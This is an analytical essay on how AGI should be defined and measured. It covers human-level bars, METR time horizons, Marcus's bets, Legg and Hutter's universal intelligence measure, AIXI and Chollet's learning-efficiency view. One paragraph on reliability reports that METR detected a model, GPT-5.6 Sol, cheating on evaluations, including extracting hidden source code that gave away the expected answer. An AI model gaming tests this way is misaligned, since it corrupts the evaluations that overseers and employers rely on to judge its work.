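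*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces their claim to functionalism, which Block describes as the view that mental states are definable by their causal roles. But a functionalist could also refuse to call the table intelligent, because it has no internal states that play the roles of belief or reasoning. The table is a problem for people who judge intelligence by behaviour alone.

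Maudlin compares judging intelligence from answers to shopping for fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that many people have spent a lot of time making imitation fruit and might be supplying the shop. Similarly, what an answer shows depends partly on whether a human brain produced it without help from a phone. Engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so the same text can be weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model.

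This is a good reply to the claim that people and machines deserve the same standard of evidence, but it doesn't justify demanding a higher level of ability from machines. The suspicious shopper should cut the apple open, but has no reason to insist that it be larger or sweeter than other apples. Legg's proposed test already allows for some of this suspicion, since its second stage lets a team look inside the system.

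The look-up table also proves less about real machines than it may seem to. Suppose a conversation lasts only 1,000 words, with just two sensible choices for each word. The table would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰¹, while the visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin calls the size "beside the point", because the example only has to show that good output and intelligence are different things. He is right about the concept, but since nobody can build the table, a real machine that converses well on any subject must be doing something more economical than looking everything up. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system of manageable size can give mostly good answers, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour,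 and not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

The realistic worry is partial look-up, where a model has memorised answers to many of the questions on a test. New problems prevent this, whether they are hard or easy. A model cannot have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. A newly invented card game would work as well, and most people could learn to play it.

### Knowing how the machine works

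In a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) raises the related objection that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes when only people are. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour, but engineers know that a language model works by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci considers this a sufficient explanation of the model's behaviour, and one that involves no understanding. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing that the known mechanism could not fully account for the system's behaviour.

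This test is too strict, because the mechanism of any computer accounts for everything the computer does. No program could ever pass, yet Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of brain cells, the test would count against human intelligence too. Vannacci could answer that people are exempt because we took the concept of intelligence from them, but then the test would not hold people and machines to the same standard. "Predicting the next piece of text" also explains little, since it describes the model's task but not how the model does it. Even according to the letter, the steps inside the model are hard to retrace.

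Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, offer a way to consider a system's inner workings without favouring people. They call two systems weakly equivalent if their outputs match. Hard equivalence would require the same step-by-step procedure and the same basic architecture, which they consider neither attainable nor desirable for AI. Strong equivalence lies between the two and requires a match on seven features of how a system works on a problem, including making and revising attempts, returning to the material over time, coping with uncertainty, responding to feedback, and deciding which problems are worth pursuing.

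Their example of weak equivalence is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits people's choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it isn't using what the instructions mean. A person who did that would not be following the task. Researchers can therefore test the look-up table objection by changing the instructions.

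Richardson and colleagues judge that current AI agents carry out some of the seven features, only appear to carry out others, and never frame the problem they are solving. Whether ordinary people would pass depends on how much of each feature the standard requires. The human examples are mostly scientists, painters and mathematicians who spend years on one problem, which risks the inflated picture of human ability that Buckner warned about. The biological examples go as low as ant colonies and slime moulds. A process standard therefore needs a human reference point as much as a performance standard does.

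### Whether machines meet the ordinary bar

A critic can accept the whole exclusion argument and still deny that machines have reached even the bar set by ordinary people. Marcus largely did this in 2023. The tasks he listed against Legg included things ordinary people do, such as coping with unusual situations while driving, answering questions about a new film, and learning the rules of a game from modest instruction.

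*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, develops the point against Chen and colleagues. It is the long version of a letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). They say that success on benchmarks shows specific abilities under controlled conditions, while general intelligence means coping flexibly with new situations. In one experiment they describe, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to stay confident.

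The exclusion argument does not answer this kind of evidence, because the people in the experiment did what the critics ask of machines. Some of the essay's other evidence is out of date. The essay plays down the mathematics that models had done by early 2026 as fast recombination of existing techniques, sometimes on obscure problems. AI systems have since proved far more famous results, which weakens the claim that they can only recombine techniques but does not show how they judge a doubtful news source.

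Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse recent writers of weakening the term AGI. They cite Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. They are right that the early definitions stressed breadth and learning over test scores. But an agent can be flexible without being a genius, and neither that definition nor the one in Goertzel and Pennachin's book requires an agent to match the best human.

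A bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk about a year and a half before Legg's remark is better evidence that the bar was once higher. The bet set five criteria for AGI, and ordinary untrained people could meet only three of them. Marcus recalls that the field generally found the criteria reasonable, so Legg was probably wrong to imply that critics had only just raised the bar.

### Removing one requirement at a time

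Chen and colleagues answer many objections by finding an intelligent being that lacks the feature said to be necessary. Stephen Hawking could hardly move, so intelligence doesn't need a capable body. People have false memories, so a machine can make things up and still be intelligent. A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year, so slow learning doesn't matter. They imagine the Oracle of Delphi giving accurate answers only when somebody asks, so intelligence doesn't need autonomy.

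Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found something "shifty" in how the article defines AGI by the cognitive tasks a human can do, but calls it an anthropocentric bias when critics mention tasks that involve moving and acting in the world. Story wrote that a disembodied alien might well be intelligent but would not have AGI on the article's definition. The word "almost" in that definition lets Chen and colleagues leave out some human abilities, and so does "cognitive", if controlling a body is not a cognitive task. They would still need a principle for deciding which abilities to leave out, and the charge of bias does not provide one.

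Another commenter, Will Conner, objected that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals, with technological help for most of his adult life. Conner also thought that calling a brain in a vat intelligent was different from calling it generally intelligent.

These complaints point to a gap in the method. Hawking shows that general intelligence doesn't require movement, Helen Keller that it doesn't require sight or hearing, and perhaps Clive Wearing that it doesn't require new long-term memories. It doesn't follow that something with none of these abilities, and no goals of its own, would be generally intelligent. No person who lacks all of them is a clear example of general intelligence. The exclusion argument counts against a rule that demands every ability on the list, because that rule would exclude Hawking, Keller and Wearing, but it doesn't count against a rule that demands most of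 them, which would exclude very few people. A language model could fail this second rule even though, for each ability it lacks, some intelligent person lacks it too.

### From "general intelligence" to "AGI"

The exclusion argument's conclusion is about general intelligence, but the public dispute is about AGI. The blog post *Turing cycles* criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from one to the other. People often use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, and the term brings to mind robots such as Commander Data from Star Trek. The post adds that human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and not in another.

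A reader of *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* replied that a definition is bad if it includes most humans. The reader argued that people had spent years reading that AGI might kill everyone and will naturally take the word to mean the kind of AI they read about. The reader added that current AI was not what people meant by AGI in the fifteen years before language models. The essay's author answered that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the reader had mentioned, is about superintelligence, as its title suggests, and that a machine equal to the best humans could also be called a superintelligence.

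A technical term doesn't have to mean what its parts mean. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms. Researchers could likewise agree to use "AGI" for a machine that matches the best human in every field. The exclusion argument would then show only that the name was misleading, not that the researchers were mistaken, because nearly everyone would lack the general intelligence it seems to describe. A misleading name might be acceptable when its usage is settled, as with "atom", but even the early definitions of "AGI" differed on whether to compare machines with people at all.

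## Arguments for a bar above the typical person

People who want AGI to mean more than ordinary human ability usually agree that people have general intelligence, but they ask more of machines for other reasons. Some want machines they can rely on, and some worry about what very capable machines could do to the world. Others think that a machine's preparation inflates its test scores, or that a mind should be able to discover something new.

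### Reliability and the calculator

In his 2023 reply to Legg, Marcus pointed out that people are bad at multiplying long numbers, but said he would never buy a calculator that was only better than the average person. Being better than the best person wouldn't be enough either, because a calculator is supposed to be right every time. He wrote that an AGI should do the things people ask of it, "decline to do those that it can't", and know the difference.

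The argument's premises are that we will depend on an AGI as we depend on other machines, and that nobody can depend in this way on a machine that makes as many mistakes as a person. Both are reasonable claims about what makes a good tool, but the objection is that they have little to do with general intelligence. An accountant has plenty of general intelligence even if she can't multiply six-digit numbers in her head, and a calculator has none even though it is right every time.

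Marcus had set a lower bar about a year and a half earlier, when he defined AGI as flexible and general, with "reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". People can meet this standard, but it is still demanding. A typical adult copies out a phone number correctly nearly every time, so a machine that managed it only four times in five would fall short, even though it can do the task.

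The required success rate makes a large difference to how capable a system appears. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons. Skilled professionals first do a set of software tasks, and the time they need serves as the measure of each task's difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. METR finds both from a fitted curve, which can be written as

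p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points make b about 0.8. If the curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute, so the length of task it can do depends heavily on how often it has to be right.

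METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30, so a small change in the required success rate can move the horizon a long way along that part of the curve. The half-minute figure is therefore only a rough illustration.

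A more recent example has a doubtful source. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gave GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. METR's results page had no figure for Astra at the start of September 2026, just before the model's release. The numbers may belong to an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Huxiu also describes the figures as time the model spends working independently, but METR says a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works on the task.

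Estimates of long time horizons are uncertain partly because METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The human times also come only from successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for people's failures would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Experts sometimes fail these tasks too, so a model with an 80% success rate isn't necessarily less reliable than they are.

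Marcus's demand that a system should know when to decline is easier to defend than the calculator comparison. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50%. If it had declined the tasks it always failed, it would have succeeded on 75% of those it attempted, without becoming better at software.

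A system can also be able to do a task and still not do what it was asked. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it detected more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Extracting the code may take considerable skill, but an employer who wanted the task done would not count it as success.

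### What exceptional people and institutions do

A reader of *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* wanted a definition that most people fail, and argued that "all the interesting stuff that humanity does" depends on abilities most people don't have. On this view, AGI matters because of the benefits and dangers that people have long associated with it, such as new medicines, new weapons and a loss of human control. These come from exceptional people and powerful institutions, so a machine with the abilities of a typical adult could meet a bar set at that level without bringing the benefits or dangers people cared about.

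The premise about exceptional people is only partly right. The Manhattan Project needed some of the best physicists alive, but it also employed more than 100,000 people, most of them not exceptional scientists. Machines can be copied, as Gubrud noted in 1997, so a company with one system of ordinary ability could soon have millions. These copies might not invent a new weapon, but they could put many people out of work or read everyone's letters for a government.

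The usual objection is that "superintelligence" already names the higher level. Besides Bostrom's book, the essay's author cited *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress that attributes human extinction to superintelligence, not to AGI. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, finds "AGI" too much like science fiction and prefers "powerful AI". Anthropic's description of powerful AI, quoted in *2025 in ai predictions*, includes intellectual abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". A comment there notes that this only means doing what a laureate could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, not making a Nobel-level discovery.

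The essay warns that a high bar can also make a dangerous system seem further off than it is. But if a low bar lets companies announce AGI and nothing dramatic follows, people may stop taking the later stages seriously.

Neither the typical-adult standard nor the best-human-per-task standard is a good way to detect danger from a system that is very good at some tasks and poor at others. A machine that could break into almost any computer network but couldn't follow the plot of a film would fail both standards and still be dangerous. Anyone mainly concerned with consequences therefore has a better reason to test for particular dangerous abilities than to raise the bar for AGI as a whole.

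### Unequal preparation

A language model is trained on far more text than any person could read. If it gets the same score as someone who has never studied the subject, the score may reflect that training text more than the model's ability. Marcus raised this objection to comparisons with "untrained humans", adding that nobody outside a company knows what is in its undisclosed training set.

One response is to require a higher score. On a test of 100 questions, a typical adult might get 80 right without having seen any of them before. If a model has memorised the answers to 70 of the 100 and also scores 80, it got only 10 of the 30 new questions right, or 33%. To match the adult's 80% on new questions, it would need to get 24 of the 30 right, for a total of 94. Raising the pass mark from 80 to 94 would therefore correct for the memorised answers.

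Adjusting the pass mark this way works only if the evaluator knows how many answers the model has memorised. If it had memorised 90 answers instead of 70, the right pass mark would be 98. If it had memorised all 100, no pass mark would work, because it could get everything right from memory. The evaluator would then need new questions, or a new kind of task if the model had also practised the same type of question thousands of times.

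A model's advantage over the typical person sometimes comes from general knowledge rather than memorised answers. For example, a model that has read every chess book still has to choose its moves. In such cases it can be fair to require a higher score, but that score should be based on how people with similar preparation perform, such as trained or skilled adults, rather than on an arbitrary increase over the median.

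ARC-AGI-3 takes the other approach, using unfamiliar puzzles. According to the AGI Society, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels, which is hard to explain by memorisation. Huxiu reports that the ARC Prize Foundation had expected machines to remain clumsy at such puzzles for longer. The foundation cautions, though, that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

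The best objection to the argument is that people are prepared too. They inherit brains shaped by millions of years of evolution, and by adulthood they have spent decades seeing, moving and dealing with others. They may be better prepared than the machine to judge the distance of a car or read a face. To be consistent, an evaluator who raises the machine's pass mark in law because it has read so much law would have to lower it for these tasks. Alternatively, the evaluator can ignore preparation and compare only what the person and the machine can do now. That is sensible for an employer, but it doesn't show how well the machine would learn something its makers never prepared it for.

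### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis thinks AGI should be able to make a major discovery. In February 2026 he proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He reasons that AGI should have all the cognitive abilities people have, and Einstein was able to derive the theory.

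*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) explains why general relativity makes a good test, using three kinds of reasoning distinguished by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when an astronomer uses Newton's law to calculate an orbit. Induction infers a rule from many cases, such as a law of motion from a long record of orbits. Abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by induction, and he couldn't deduce its basic premises, because deduction has to start from premises. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's premises, but not come up with them.

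Training data that stops at 1911 would contain one of the main conceptual steps toward general relativity, because Einstein had by then published the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects inside a small closed room. The system would still have to connect gravity with curved space and time and find the right equations. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) describes another version of the test, which stops at 1901 and asks for special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time. This version comes closer to testing whether a machine can question an accepted premise, in this case that time passes at the same rate for everyone.

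Success would be strong evidence that a system can form a deep new theory without having read the answer. It would not show that the system can do ordinary tasks, such as following a conversation between four people or learning an office job. Failure would show very little about general intelligence, because fewer than two billion people were alive in 1911 and only one of them produced the theory. Hassabis can reply that he is asking what the human kind of mind can do, not what each person can do. That is a consistent reason for the best-human-per-task standard, though the exclusion argument implies that "AGI" would still be a misleading name for it.

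Researchers have built small versions of the test. Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that the model has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words). According to Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, Hla told the model about phenomena that physicists of the time could observe, and about Einstein's thought experiment with a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and imitated the language of old physics texts.

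Hla's result is weak evidence about the largest models, which are hundreds of times bigger. But it may be impossible to train a model of that size on old text alone, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models learn from. A failure could then reflect a shortage of training text rather than an inability to form new theories. Success could also be misleading. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text supposedly from before 1930, and Zhang reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because wrongly dated documents and scanning errors had let later knowledge into the training text.

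An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues avoids both problems by using simulated planetary systems that all obey Newton's laws. They gave a model data from many of these systems to see whether it would find the law of gravity. It produced a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. A model can evidently learn a lot about orbits without finding the simple rule behind them.

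VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The problem had been open for 167 years, so the proof is a discovery in any normal sense of the word. But mathematicians had already stated the problem, whereas Einstein had to decide that gravity needed a new theory and what kind of theory it should be. According to the article, human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

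In METR's tests that November, models also had trouble choosing what was worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Most people would do badly at this task too, so the result is evidence that models fall short of METR's researchers, but not that they fall short of typical adults.

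### The ten Marcus and Brundage tasks

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can perform eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. They left out physical tasks. Their terms, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, allow some tailoring of a system to each task, but not ten completely separate systems.

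They describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as close to the limits of the most proficient people. The full wording makes some of them harder than that:

| Task | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters | A typical person |
| Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies | A typical person who reads novels |
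| Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts | An expert |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve new puzzles in it | A typical person, with some practice at games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | An expert |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Almost nobody |
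| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Almost nobody |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Almost nobody |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Almost nobody |
| Turn arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | An expert in one field; almost nobody across all fields |

Professional programmers often write programs of 10,000 lines, but very few could reliably write one without bugs. For the mathematical task, a later clarification suggests testing the system on twenty papers from different areas and requiring it to succeed on all of them, though it limits the background mathematics the proofs may rely on. Someone who can do the task for algebra papers may need months to learn enough geometry to do it for geometry papers.

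On this count, a typical person could do three of the tasks, and a lawyer perhaps four. George Bernard Shaw, who won a Nobel Prize in Literature and an Oscar for a screenplay, might have managed six if he had also learned to play video games. A reader of the bet commented that the books, screenplays and scientific discoveries came close to requiring superintelligence, and that the terms probably favored Marcus.

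A definition of AGI that required eight out of ten would therefore exclude everyone. But Marcus and Brundage agreed only that such a score would be "strong evidence" for the "General" in AGI, which doesn't entitle either of them to treat a score of five as evidence against AGI. The AGI Society notes that Marcus cited the tasks in September 2026 when he responded to Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived. The tasks are a fair reply if Marcus meant that Huang had offered no comparable evidence, but a poor one if he meant that a system that fails them can't be an AGI.

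In 2025 Marcus also co-signed *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the bar at a well-educated adult. This is compatible with his definition from before the Legg exchange, since both require breadth and roughly human reliability, with his complaint about untrained people, since a well-educated adult has had some preparation, and with the ten tasks, if they are only evidence. It doesn't fit his calculator argument, because well-educated adults also make mistakes in long multiplication. Marcus could say that the calculator argument is about what we should want from AI, while the definition is about what should be called AGI. But he treated these as the same question in his 2023 reply, so the two positions are consistent only if he now separates them.

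## Definitions that drop the human reference

Marcus and Hassabis set a higher bar for AGI than Legg's minimal version does, but all three base it on what people can do. Some researchers think this is the wrong measure. Engineers don't judge a lorry's engine by whether it has reached the level of a horse, and if intelligence has its own scale, there is no need to choose between typical and exceptional people as the standard. Legg helped develop the best-known scale of this kind sixteen years before he remarked on bars that most humans wouldn't pass.

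### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted an absolute measure. An IQ score only ranks a person within a group, and a group of machines would change every time somebody built a better one. Their formula is

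Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with one term in the sum for every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the rewards define the goal.
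- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen reference computer.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

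Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for far more. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because there is no plain average over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose to favor simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that preferring simple explanations is part of being intelligent.

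Three environments are enough to show how the sum works. The first two are adapted from games in the paper:

- Alternation has two buttons. In round k, the agent receives 2⁻ᵏ if it presses a different button from last time, and nothing otherwise.
- On the slide, resting at the bottom in round k pays 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴. Climbing pays nothing, but sliding down in the next round pays 2⁻ᵏ, where k is now the number of that round.
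- Chess pays 1 for beating a fixed opponent.

A chess specialist beats its opponent at chess, but in the two small games it always presses the same button and always rests at the bottom of the slide. A simple planner plays both small games perfectly but loses at chess. The complexities below are invented, and real ones would be much larger.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Planner's reward |
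|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Slide | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist's weighted rewards add up to about 0.005 and the planner's to about 0.083, roughly 17 times as much. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue very low on their scale for the same reason. Learning speed also affects the score, because the early rounds carry the largest rewards. An agent that began to alternate only in round 5 would get 1/16 from the first game instead of 1/2.

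However, the ranking depends on the reference computer. Suppose its programming language had the rules of chess built in, so that describing the chess environment took only 2 bits. Chess would then have a weight of 1/4, and the specialist would score about 0.25, three times as much as the planner. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the problem and suggest using only simple reference computers, expecting the choice among them to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. But Bennett (2025) points out in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that a suitable choice of computer can make any software agent optimal.

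Others object to the weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran argued that without an objectively correct probability distribution over problems, nothing could be universally intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense, and an agent could only be good at the mixture of problems that somebody chose.

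### AIXI, the ideal agent

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is and gives simpler ones a higher initial probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted that observation well and lowers the others. It then considers every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

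No person could score higher than AIXI, because AIXI has the maximum score by definition, and no person could keep track of infinitely many hypotheses. A specialist could still beat it at one task. Deep Blue, for example, starts a game already knowing the rules of chess, while AIXI has to work out that it is playing chess. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not even score well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, but they had no experimental results.

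Nobody can build AIXI. Finding K(μ) means finding the shortest program that produces a given description, but some candidate programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Even if K were known, working through all the possible futures would be impractical. Because K can't be computed, nobody can calculate Υ exactly for an ordinary agent either. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by testing agents on a large random sample of environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) warn that a practical test is not straightforward, since the measure is computable only asymptotically. More computing can bring an estimate closer to the true value, but one can never know that the estimate is exact.

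### Efficiency in learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. The measure must account for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (how much practice it gets), and how far the test situations differ from the ones it practised on. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on tasks they didn't know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

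Counting skills gives different results from measuring how well a system handles unfamiliar situations, because developers can increase skill by adding data or built-in knowledge. Chollet describes a program that stores a good action for each of a huge number of video game situations and, in a new situation, uses the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited training data, it could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling anything truly unfamiliar.

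OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, was more skilled than most human players but learned far less efficiently. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years of play. If a professional needs 20,000 hours of practice, that is about 20,000 times as much. The system beat top human players, although it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

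Chollet uses this difference to explain why good chess is impressive in a person but not necessarily in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must be good at learning, whereas a chess program's skill may come from its programmers. His formal definition therefore separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. For a game-playing network, the learning system is the training process and the skill program is the finished network.

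It is less clear whether to score a language model's training process or the finished model. The training process needs far more text than any person reads, but the finished model may pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about AIXI. They say people should compare it with a training algorithm, or else give it the same training data as the finished model.

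In everyday use, people may mean more by intelligence than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises this doubt but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Chen and colleagues' example of the chess master who took ten years to learn is a difficult case for Chollet only if intelligence means what someone can do now. Chollet can agree that the slow and fast learners are equally good at chess and still say that the fast one showed more intelligence in learning it.

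Chollet nevertheless keeps a human reference in the choice of tasks. The "No Free Lunch" theorem shows that no problem-solving method beats any other on average when every possible problem counts equally, so a measure has to favour some problems. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments. Chollet limits the range to tasks relevant to people, which he thinks is the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb but would not survive long on Venus, and a fitness test does not need to cover conditions there.

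To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet would limit starting knowledge to what people seem to be born with, including a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The ARC-AGI puzzles follow this plan. People determine which tasks count, but a machine could still learn them faster than any person.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence and the artificial scientist

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues accept much of Chollet's definition but object to the word "general" and to measuring progress against people. They want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks.

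They don't expect one system to master everything. They argue that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on folding proteins will fold them better than one that must also fold laundry. They use a similar argument to reject Legg and Hutter's measure as infeasible, because finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This objection is weak because most of the weight in that measure falls on simple environments, and one learning method can serve many tasks at once. The measure can also still be used to compare systems even if none can reach the top of the scale.

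The measure Goldfeder and colleagues propose needs more detail before anyone can use it. Suppose one system learns nine new tasks in an hour each but never learns a tenth, while another learns all ten in a day each. Which system counts as faster depends on how the measure combines results across tasks. The measure also lacks Chollet's correction for prior knowledge and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined, although it determines which tasks beyond human ability count.

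This definition also still compares the system with humans. If "exceed humans" means exceeding even the best humans, superhuman adaptable intelligence is a stricter version of the best-human-per-task standard, and it allows time for learning.

Bennett proposes an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It must be able to choose what to investigate, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. Bennett counts efficiency with both data and energy as part of adaptability. Legg and Hutter disagree about physical resources, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

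Bennett also criticises measures that treat intelligence as a property of software alone. The same program can succeed or fail depending on the hardware that runs it and the world it acts in, so Bennett would assess all three together. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and at least one more. This rule doesn't require weighting the tasks, but it often gives no ranking. If a machine could do everything a scientist does except calm a frightened laboratory animal, and could also do something the scientist couldn't, neither would be more adaptable. Using a "human scientist" as the standard also brings back the question of whether that means a Nobel laureate or a competent technician.

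### Whether people are generally intelligent

The case against a human standard relies partly on the claim that people are not generally intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues think people feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots. They point to Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who would lose to programs that are not especially hard to write. In their view he is good at chess only compared with other people. Chollet notes that people are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route.

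Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that people are not general, because a general agent must be able to learn anything that another agent can learn. Narrow AI systems can recover passwords from the sound of typing and predict a person's age and sex from an image of the retina. People without computers can't do these things and probably couldn't learn to.

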